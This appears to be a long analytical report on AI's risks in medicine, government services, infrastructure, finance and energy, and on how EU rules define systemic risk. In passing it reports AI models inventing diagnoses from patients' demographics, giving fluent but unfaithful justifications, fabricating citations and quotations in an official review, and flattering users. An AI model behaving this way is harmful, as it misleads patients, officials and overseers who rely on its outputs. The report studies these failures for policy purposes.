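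One case concerned a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated a reaction to antibiotics as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The simulated panel started with a question about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. But a model working from a case file answered that question, and a real patient might have been too ashamed to admit swallowing the sanitiser.

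The difficult cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and two have something dangerous. A system that flags both but also wrongly flags 5% of the others would send about 50 people for scans they don't need.

The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were generalists who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date.

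### When cost stands for need

A medical system can predict its target accurately and still treat patients unfairly if the target is wrong. The classic example is an older tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

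The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Although sicker people generally cost more, a woman who can't get time off work to see a specialist costs less than an equally ill woman who can, so the tool would score her as healthier. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

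The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The tool did not use race as an input. It also passed an obvious fairness check, because Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

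Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the people with the worst predicted health at each score.

Buying a different product might not have avoided the bias, because an industry review of the ten most widely used tools of this kind judged them all by how well they predicted cost. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to make the tool predict a combination of cost and health, the bias fell by 84%.

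### Same symptoms, different patient

A general-purpose model's medical advice can vary with how a patient is described, even if nobody chose a bad target for the model. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, changing the description of the patient but not the symptoms. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for those described as having high incomes (UCSF, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*).

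The largest difference was in mental health assessments, which were recommended to LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as to other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

The differences in advice that Omar and colleagues found did not match clinical guidelines or what doctors would recommend. They also went in both directions, so some groups risked unnecessary procedures while poorer patients risked missing useful scans. Other differences might be reasonable, such as when a doctor keeps a homeless patient in hospital overnight but would send someone else home to rest.

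Newer models have not consistently improved. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on 500 emergency cases and seemed worse on several measures. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested more recent models on dental X-rays. Adding details about the patient changed the treatment plan in 9% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The urgency of treatment almost never changed for GPT-5.4 or Claude. These figures don't show which groups did worse, and a model may also change its answer when someone repeats the same question.

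*Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology*, a small pilot study of gum disease diagnosis, found no statistically significant demographic bias in GPT-4o or Gemini Pro, but a pilot of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

Stereotypes may influence models most when medical information is missing. Siddharth Vohra, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked models to describe a medical image that he had deliberately left out. In 18% of cases they invented a diagnosis based on the patient's age, gender and race instead of asking for the image. When the question was about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77% of young Black patients. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found that two models overrepresented Black people in example cases they wrote of sarcoidosis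 and several other diseases.

Most of these studies used short written cases, and some deliberately drew attention to a patient's identity. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* warns that such results don't directly predict errors in patient care. A doctor may ignore the model's advice, or the patient's notes may not mention income or sexuality.

### What people get from a chatbot

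People who consult a chatbot at home have to decide what to tell it and how to interpret its answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by giving 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asking what might be wrong and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

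When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone identified the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them. People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

Many participants left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on correct suggestions from the chatbot. Small differences in wording also changed its advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

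Tests in which a second AI model played the patient did not reveal these failures, so simulations like Microsoft's are a poor guide to how well the public would do with the same technology. But Bean and colleagues' participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms that a user has left out. The experiment is good evidence that those chatbots added little to a web search, but not that they made people worse off overall.

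### Doctors without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight them on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* ranks colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors. But doctors who get used to the highlighting may find fewer adenomas without it.

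Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after, counting only those done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

After the tool was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used AI, so they could not choose to examine the easier patients without it. But the comparison between the periods before and after its introduction was not randomised, so the patients could have differed. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas whatever equipment they use.

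Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than without AI before the tool arrived. Chance could explain the gap, but so could later patients having fewer adenomas.

Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when AI wasn't highlighting growths for them, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A better study would give the tool to a random half of the doctors and later test everyone without it.

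### Chatbots and mental health

Many people already use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13.1% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Most of those who had done so found the advice helpful.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT worsened anyone's condition, since many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot. But at this scale, a small change in how the model responds affects a very large number of people in danger.

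OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable answers in its tests of such conversations from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for the tests, so it does not follow that 9% of those 1.2 million people get a bad answer.

A chatbot designed for therapy can help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Symptoms among Therabot users with depression fell by an average of 51%, significantly more than on the waiting list. However, this kind of comparison can exaggerate the benefit because people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment. The researchers also monitored Therabot's conversations for safety, whereas clinicians rarely monitor ordinary chatbots. Ordinary chatbots also tend to agree with users, which could harm someone who is losing touch with reality.

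### How a fault could become a public-health problem

A fault in medical software becomes a public-health risk when many hospitals share it, nobody checks the output independently and the harm takes a long time to appear. For example, a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year for breast cancer can expect about 16 interval cancers at the Swedish trial's rate. If a faulty software update raised that by 20%, to about 19, nobody there would notice, because the number can easily vary by four from year to year by chance.

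If 100 such hospitals install the same update, about 310 more women will have an interval cancer. As with the thousand clinics that shared a wrong dose, someone has to combine the hospitals' figures to see the problem. Some of these cancers take up to two years to appear, so the faulty version could remain in use long after the first women were harmed.

A second radiologist might have found some of those cancers sooner. Hospitals that use AI to save reading time give up part of this check, even if the arrangement works better on average. A human check is also less useful if doctors lose skill or rarely disagree with the software. If the software fails completely, as in an outage, doctors have to work without it at short notice.

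Hospitals and developers already use several safeguards, including local validation, in which a hospital tests a system on its own patients before relying on it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where the AI read 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The trial showed that the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed adjusting because the new cases differed from the 115,973 older mammograms used in earlier tests. The researchers found no systematic differences between demographic groups but recommend continuous monitoring.

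Updates need checking too, even when they improve a system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography system. The older version gave its top risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, in which two radiologists read only the top-scoring examinations, the older version would leave 12.9% of those cancers to a single radiologist and the newer one 6.5%.

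Monitoring after deployment also needs a measure that doesn't come from the system. The US tool's cost predictions looked accurate for years, but laboratory results would have exposed the problem. For colonoscopy, a centre could schedule regular sessions without AI and track how many adenomas each doctor finds.

These safeguards work best for products that a hospital buys and installs. Medical device rules generally depend on what the maker intends a product to do, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside them even if doctors use it for diagnosis. If a doctor consults one on her phone, the hospital may not know which model she used or whether its provider recently changed it.

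## Public services and infrastructure that depend on a few AI providers

Government agencies now use AI when they make decisions about benefits, immigration and policing, and the people affected may never learn what part it played. Someone whose benefits stop because of an official error has only one government to complain to, while a patient who distrusts a hospital's software can often get a second opinion elsewhere. Governments, like hospitals, banks and airports, also depend on a small number of suppliers for their software, cloud computing and AI models.

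### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The two best-known failures of automated government decisions happened before language models were widely used. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records gave only a yearly total, so the system divided that by 26.

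Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. Unless she could find her old payslips, she would owe the government money.

At its height, the system produced about 20,000 such discrepancies a week, about as many as officials had previously investigated in a year. When a tribunal overturned some of the debts, the government didn't appeal, so it avoided a public ruling on the method and kept using it. The government conceded a court case in November 2019 and later agreed to refund A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that the responsible department had received legal advice against averaging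 before the scheme began.

The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to identify childcare benefit claims that were likely to be wrong. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who checked high-scoring claims weren't told why the scores were high. Parents who had made small mistakes had to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model influenced which parents were suspected, but people wrote the harsh repayment rule, and the courts upheld it for years.

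In both countries, an agency acted on a computer's output and left citizens to prove it wrong, which could easily happen with a language model too. Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could reproduce its mistake with a calculator, but nobody can reproduce a language model's mistake that way. A language model can also give reasons for its output, which the Dutch model didn't, but those reasons may be wrong even when they are fluent. A language model could also have helped the student, by identifying from her payslips that she was out of work for half the year or by helping her write her appeal.

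### Language models in government offices

Governments mostly use language models to summarise and draft documents, while an official makes the decision. In a UK Home Office pilot, a model summarised asylum interviews. The department's evaluation (2025) found that the summaries saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. But the evaluation excluded 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript.

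US police forces use Draft One, a product that writes police reports from body-camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that the product did not keep its original drafts. If a report contradicts the video, a defence lawyer may therefore be unable to tell whether the officer or the AI made the mistake. Since January 2026, California has required its police to keep the first draft and disclose the use of AI.

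Some errors have been much cruder. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a US government team had used a language model to choose which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a 2025 review of automated welfare penalties. The review, written partly with GPT-4o, cited publications that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from the court case that brought down Robodebt.

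These cases show how errors get into official work, but not how many people have lost a benefit or a visa because of one.

### Why the decisions are hard to contest

Suppose an AI summary of an asylum interview omits the arrest of the applicant's brother. The official reads the summary, sees little evidence of danger and refuses the claim. His letter gives his reasons honestly, but the applicant doesn't know that a summary exists or that it left out the arrest.

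The problem is harder when a model both recommends a decision and writes the reasons for it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that courts have long-established ways to test whether an official's stated reasons are the real ones, such as cross-examination and sworn testimony, but no reliable equivalent for a model. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified it plausibly each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of the pairs tested, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.04% when it reasoned before answering. Newer models may therefore contradict themselves much less, though a consistent explanation can still be false.

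The number of decisions is another obstacle to human review. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a year and 2% are wrong, affecting 20,000 people. Twenty reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year and spend half an hour on each case can check 64,000 decisions, or 6.4%. If they choose cases at random and spot every error, they will estimate the error rate very accurately but help only about 1,280 of the 20,000 people. The rest have to notice the mistake and appeal. A second AI system could check every case, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues object that someone would then have to check that system's reliability.

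Suppliers can also keep their methods secret. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers, who could lose their jobs over low scores. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to argue that this denied them due process, and the district later settled.

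Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that human officials can be opaque too. A caseworker may refuse a claim on a hunch and write down a more respectable reason. A model's decision is easier to check in one respect, because an investigator can rerun the case with a different name or nationality and see whether the result changes. This requires access to the version of the model that handled the case and to the agency's instructions and documents.

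### One faulty file

Agencies and companies can also lose a service because of a supplier they rarely think about. CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells software that monitors computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows computers, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines.

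CrowdStrike let cautious customers run an older version of its program, but it sent files of this type to everyone at once, so even a hospital that had done everything right could be affected that night. Hospital staff couldn't open patient records or scans. Tully and colleagues (2025), in a study of 2,232 US hospital networks in *JAMA Network Open*, found signs of disruption at 759. Some banks' customers couldn't log in, and airports checked in passengers by hand.

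The length of the disruption depended partly on the customer. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its system for assigning crews fell behind, while other US airlines recovered sooner.

A failure at an AI provider would be easier to fix in one respect, because most customers reach the model over the internet and the provider can restore service for everyone without anyone visiting each machine. But a faulty update might also leave the model running and giving worse answers, and that error could affect everyone who uses the model for months.

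### The outages of November 2026

Seven large organisations reported technical failures within a week in November 2026. The table shows the causes they gave, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
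| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said AI had not caused its outage. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

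AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and authorities urged organisations to fix them quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, had failed to restart after this patching. His account may be consistent with the agency's, since organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance.

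Installing patches without first testing them can be sensible, even though it causes outages. Attackers can work out a flaw from the patch that fixes it, and Google reported in November that they were using language models to do this. Suppose installing a patch immediately carries a 2% risk of a one-day outage, while testing it for a week first carries a 1% risk of a break-in that takes 30 days to repair. The expected loss is 0.02 days for installing immediately and 0.3 days for waiting. If thousands of organisations install patches immediately, there will be more outages and fewer break-ins.

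One of the best arguments that AI makes infrastructure safer is that it can find flaws before criminals do. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not yet as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. If so, the benefit of finding flaws early depends heavily on how fast people can write, test and install the fixes.

### Banks and markets

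In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed among the main dangers of AI in finance dependence on a few suppliers and trading that makes markets more closely correlated. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that year, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022. Only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

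Suppose ten funds each hold £100 million of the same bond, and buyers can absorb £200 million of it a day without a sharp fall in price. If the funds use different models, bad news might lead two of them to sell that day. If they all use the same model, they may try to sell £1 billion at once. The price then drops, and investors who bought with borrowed money may have to sell as well.

Something similar happened without modern AI in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar computerised strategies suffered heavy losses within days. Khandani and Lo, who studied the episode, suspected that one fund had sold quickly to raise cash, pushing down the value of what the others held.

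Some evidence suggests that AI could also make traders less likely to copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic trading experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them copy more. But each trader in such experiments receives separate information, whereas real funds that send the same news to the same model could all sell at once without copying each other.

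### Electricity

AI also puts pressure on the electricity supply. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In April, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of world electricity demand, up from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. These totals include data centres that do no AI work.

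The strain on power grids is mostly local. The November report counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*), which is roughly Britain's peak demand. If developers build every planned data centre, those in some of the main growth markets would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak (Eastmoney, 2026, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*), but the IEA expects some projects to fail.

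This uncertainty is a problem for grid companies. A developer might ask for a 300-megawatt connection but use only 100 megawatts for the first few years. If the grid company builds lines and power stations for the full amount, other customers may pay for capacity that nobody uses. But in a region with spare power stations, a data centre with large and steady demand can lower everyone's bills by spreading the fixed costs over more electricity.

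Sudden changes in demand are harder to manage. The IEA reports that the load from servers in AI data centres can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Data centres can also react together to the same disturbance. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, about 60 of them switched to their own backup power at almost the same moment to protect themselves. The grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, and operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage down. Batteries can smooth such changes, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

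Energy companies also use AI to monitor transformers and other grid equipment for signs of failure, and to carry more electricity over existing lines, which can postpone building expensive new ones. These tools are often specialised systems, so a grid company can use them without depending on a chatbot provider.

### Keeping a second supplier

Having a second AI provider protects a customer from outages, but much less so if both providers depend on the same network company. If each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, a customer that relies on one loses about 44 hours of service a year. With two providers that fail independently, a customer that can switch at once loses only about 13 minutes. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a network company they share, however, both are down together for about nine hours a year. This risk is realistic, because a fault at the internet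 company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude in November 2025.

Governments can also lose a supplier for political reasons. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. In February 2026, President Trump ordered the agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute about military uses, and a judge temporarily blocked the order in March. An agency that had built its work around Anthropic's models would have had to replace them quickly. Foreign governments are even more exposed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that a country can lose access to chips, cloud computing or the model itself.

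One recommendation is that governments buy systems that let an agency replace one model with another without redesigning its work. This costs more, because staff have to test two models and keep instructions for both up to date. It can also be unfair. If an agency sends half its benefit claims to each model, two people with identical circumstances may get different answers. The agency could avoid most of this unfairness by sending every claim to one model and using the other as a backup and to check a sample of claims.

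### Working without AI

A second supplier doesn't help if the whole network is down, so some services need a manual fallback. Suppose an office processes 10,000 claims a week with AI, but its 50 staff can process only 40 each without it. A week's outage would leave 8,000 claims waiting. The office could start with claims from people who have no other income, if it can identify them without the AI system.

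A fallback matters much more for payments than for penalties. A family that receives no benefits for a week may go hungry, while a week's delay in sending debt letters harms hardly anyone. An agency could therefore suspend penalties during an outage and use its staff to keep payments going. The staff would need regular practice at working without AI, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

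### Records and audit rights

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want agencies to keep a record of each AI-assisted decision, including the inputs, the model version, the instructions and the sources it used. With this record, the asylum applicant's lawyer could discover that the summary had left out the arrest. Investigators could also check thousands of other cases for the same mistake. But the records would contain a lot of sensitive information, and anyone who stole them could learn why people had fled their countries.

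Keeping full records of everything would be excessive, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for more serious uses. A court could use AI for internal research memos with few formalities. If it used AI to recommend bail or sentences, it would have to tell the defendant, keep a record of the model's reasoning, have a person approve each decision, and allow appeals.

A record held by the agency still doesn't show how the provider trained or tested the model. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, and found that none outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Duties there fall mainly on the organisations that buy or use AI. An agency in such a country would probably have to negotiate audit rights in its contract. A large ministry might succeed, but a small town usually has to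 accept the provider's standard terms or do without the product. Several towns could buy together and share the cost of an auditor, though they would then all depend on the same provider.

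## How EU rules make providers identify systemic risks

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for systemic risks before and after release and to report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also make a provider explain how it tested a model, which a small town can rarely do. Providers are well placed to look for these risks because they can detect problems that their customers can't, such as a small bias spread over thousands of employers. But the EU's Code of Practice names only four systemic risks, and the providers that sign it decide which others count. The four don't include discrimination or wrong answers about voting or medicine.

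### Which models the rules cover

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the threshold of 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that the model qualifies. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold.

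The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the compute used to train a model, not the model's effect on society. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) warn in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that it could miss a small model that critical services depend on and include a huge one that hardly anyone uses. The second route can partly correct this because the Commission can consider a model's reach when judging its impact. The Act presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. A provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold.

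Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack.

The article says little about how to do any of this, so independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Providers can also comply in other ways. Those that follow the Code are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), though the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

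### A hiring model goes through the Code

The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has two tracks for identifying risks. On one track, every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks:

- **Weapons of mass destruction.** The model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident.
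- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The fourth risk, manipulation, could include a provider secretly inserting political arguments into everyday conversations. It would not normally include a chatbot giving voters the wrong deadline by mistake, because the Code describes manipulation as strategic.

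Every other risk has to qualify through the open track. Suppose a provider releases the 200-billion-parameter model, and a software company builds it into a recruitment program that 2,000 employers across the EU use. The model shortlists applicants over 50 slightly less often than equally qualified younger ones.

The provider first lists risks that could be systemic, drawing on five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix's examples include non-discrimination, democratic processes, public mental health, critical infrastructure and concentration of power. The provider must also consider published research, incidents and what it has learned from similar models. Audits have already found age bias in language models, so a provider would find it hard to justify leaving it off this first list.

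Next, the provider examines the nature of each risk under Appendix 1.2. The first three characteristics in the table are essential and come from the Act's definition. The other six can support a finding that a risk is systemic but can't replace the first three.

| Characteristic | Age bias in the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Disputed |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Probably, if many employers overlook good applicants |
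| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Yes, if the bias comes from the model |
| Increases with capabilities | Unclear |
| Increases with reach | Yes |
| Can happen fast | Yes, because one update can reach every employer |
| Sets off other risks or chain reactions | Possibly |
| Hard to reverse | Partly, because a gap in someone's career remains |
| A few actors or events can cause it | Yes, because one provider trains the model |

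The risk could fail the criterion in the third row if the software company had told the model to prefer recent graduates, because the bias would then come from that instruction and would not reach other products built on the model. The criterion in the second row is easier to meet. Hacker and colleagues argue that biased hiring distorts the market because it prevents employers from finding the best workers, and that "Union market" should in any case include the fundamental rights that shape it.

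The provider then looks at sources of risk under Appendix 1.3. Several apply to the example: discriminatory bias, the number of business users and end users, the level of human oversight, and the vulnerability of the social environment. Older people who lose their jobs may already find it hard to get another, so the same bias could harm them more than it would harm younger applicants. The listed sources help the provider understand a risk, but the presence of one doesn't make the risk systemic.

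Finally, the provider decides which of the listed risks are systemic. For this model, this depends mostly on the first row of the table.

### Is the bias specific to advanced models?

Weaker models are biased too, and some of the best evidence of age bias comes from fairly small models. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

Under the strictest reading, a risk counts as systemic only if weaker models don't pose that category of risk at all. Age discrimination would fail this test, but so would cyberattacks, since older models can also assist them. The Code's list of specified risks, which includes cyberattacks, would then make little sense.

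Under the broadest reading, a risk meets the requirement if the most advanced models have the capability that causes it, even if other models have it too. Age bias would meet the requirement because these models can write and judge text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this reading but conclude that the law doesn't support it, because the Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, and the AI Office's guidelines exclude generic abilities.

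That leaves the middle meaning, under which a risk is specific if its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models. This fits both the Act's general notion of risk and Recital 110, which states that systemic risks increase with capabilities. Oddly, it also means that even severe bias is not a systemic risk if a provider's old and new models are equally biased.

The answer can also depend on what the provider counts. Suppose an older model put applicants over 50 at a disadvantage of 4 percentage points and screened 1 million of them a year, so 40,000 missed a shortlist because of their age. The new model reduces the gap to 2 points but screens 10 million, so 200,000 miss out. The risk to each applicant has halved, but the total harm is five times as large. A critic who points to the total would still have to show that employers switched because the new model was more capable,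 not because it was cheaper or came free with their office software.

Whether bias counts as a risk specific to more capable models may depend on the group it affects. Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect prejudice was stronger in larger models, so it could qualify. Bias against Black names probably would not, because Gao and colleagues found no significant sign of it in newer models. False answers are also hard to describe as specific to better models if those models give fewer of them. One study cited by Hacker and colleagues found false references in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. However, people may trust a better model more and check it less.

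The Code also has a practical gap. A provider has to test both the new model and the old one to find out whether the new one is more biased, but the Code requires detailed model evaluations for risks that the provider has already identified as systemic. A provider that relies on published studies could therefore drop age bias from the list without measuring it in its own model.

### What happens next

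If age bias stays on the list, the provider has to write scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one, an update might widen the gap between older and younger applicants, 2,000 employers might each see too few cases to notice, and older applicants might spend an extra year out of work. The provider then evaluates the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and monitors the model after release.

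Providers must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they must define measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin. For example, a provider might accept an age gap of up to 1 point. If tests found a gap of 0.8 points with a possible error of 0.5 points, the true gap might be 1.3, so the provider should not treat the model as safely below the limit. It could then retrain the model, forbid its use in hiring or delay the release.

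If a provider leaves age bias off its list of systemic risks, other parts of EU law still matter. The AI Act treats recruitment as a "high-risk" use, a separate category based on an AI system's purpose rather than its model's capability, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. The high-risk rules put duties on the software company and the employers, but the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Laws against discrimination apply in the meantime, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect bias before using them.

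National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Even a well-prepared authority could miss a gap of 2 points if it inspected one employer at a time, so the provider's own assessment would still be useful after 2027.

The result would be different if the model ranked candidates on LinkedIn. Unlike the 2,000 employers' recruitment program, LinkedIn is one of the online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health, whether or not they use an advanced model. Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does.

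### The dispute over the list

The Code's two tracks are a compromise that followed a public argument in 2025. On 11 March, the Commission published the drafters' third version (European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025)). This version had a compulsory list of four risks and a second list that providers could choose to consider. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* points out that discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to the optional one. Risks to democratic processes and the environment were also optional.

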